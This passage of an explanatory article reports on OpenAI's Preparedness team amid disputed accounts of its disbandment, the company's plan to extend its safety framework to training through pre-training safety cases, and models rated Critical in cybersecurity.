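Thresholds also depend on the people who apply them. OpenAI created a Preparedness team as part of its 2023 framework, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly before it announced that Astra might be Critical.

OpenAI denied this. In a statement added to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), a spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin notes that the two accounts mostly agree about the arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are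 responsible for separate subjects. They differ on whether this is still a Preparedness team.

Whether somebody still compares the dangers matters more than the label. A cyber specialist may judge hacking ability better than a generalist, but some risks come from combinations, such as a model that is skilled at hacking and can also act alone for long periods. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could make those comparisons. The 2025 framework assigns the formal reviews to that group, so splitting up the team wouldn't by itself break OpenAI's rules. But it could leave the group with less thorough evidence, which outsiders would struggle to detect.

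In the same month, OpenAI announced a plan to rewrite the framework and extend its rules to training. The extension makes sense because the company's most serious problems over the summer arose before release. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, told reporters that with AI "you should expect the unexpected" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

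OpenAI has since described parts of what the new rules might contain. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November it said that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release.

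A review before each training run would address much of what critics disliked about the Critical level, since OpenAI would have to make its safety argument before building the model. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

By early December, OpenAI still did not appear to have published the new framework. It had also rated its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical in cybersecurity, which brought the number of models at that level to three. OpenAI had expected to define the level's safeguards before any model reached it.
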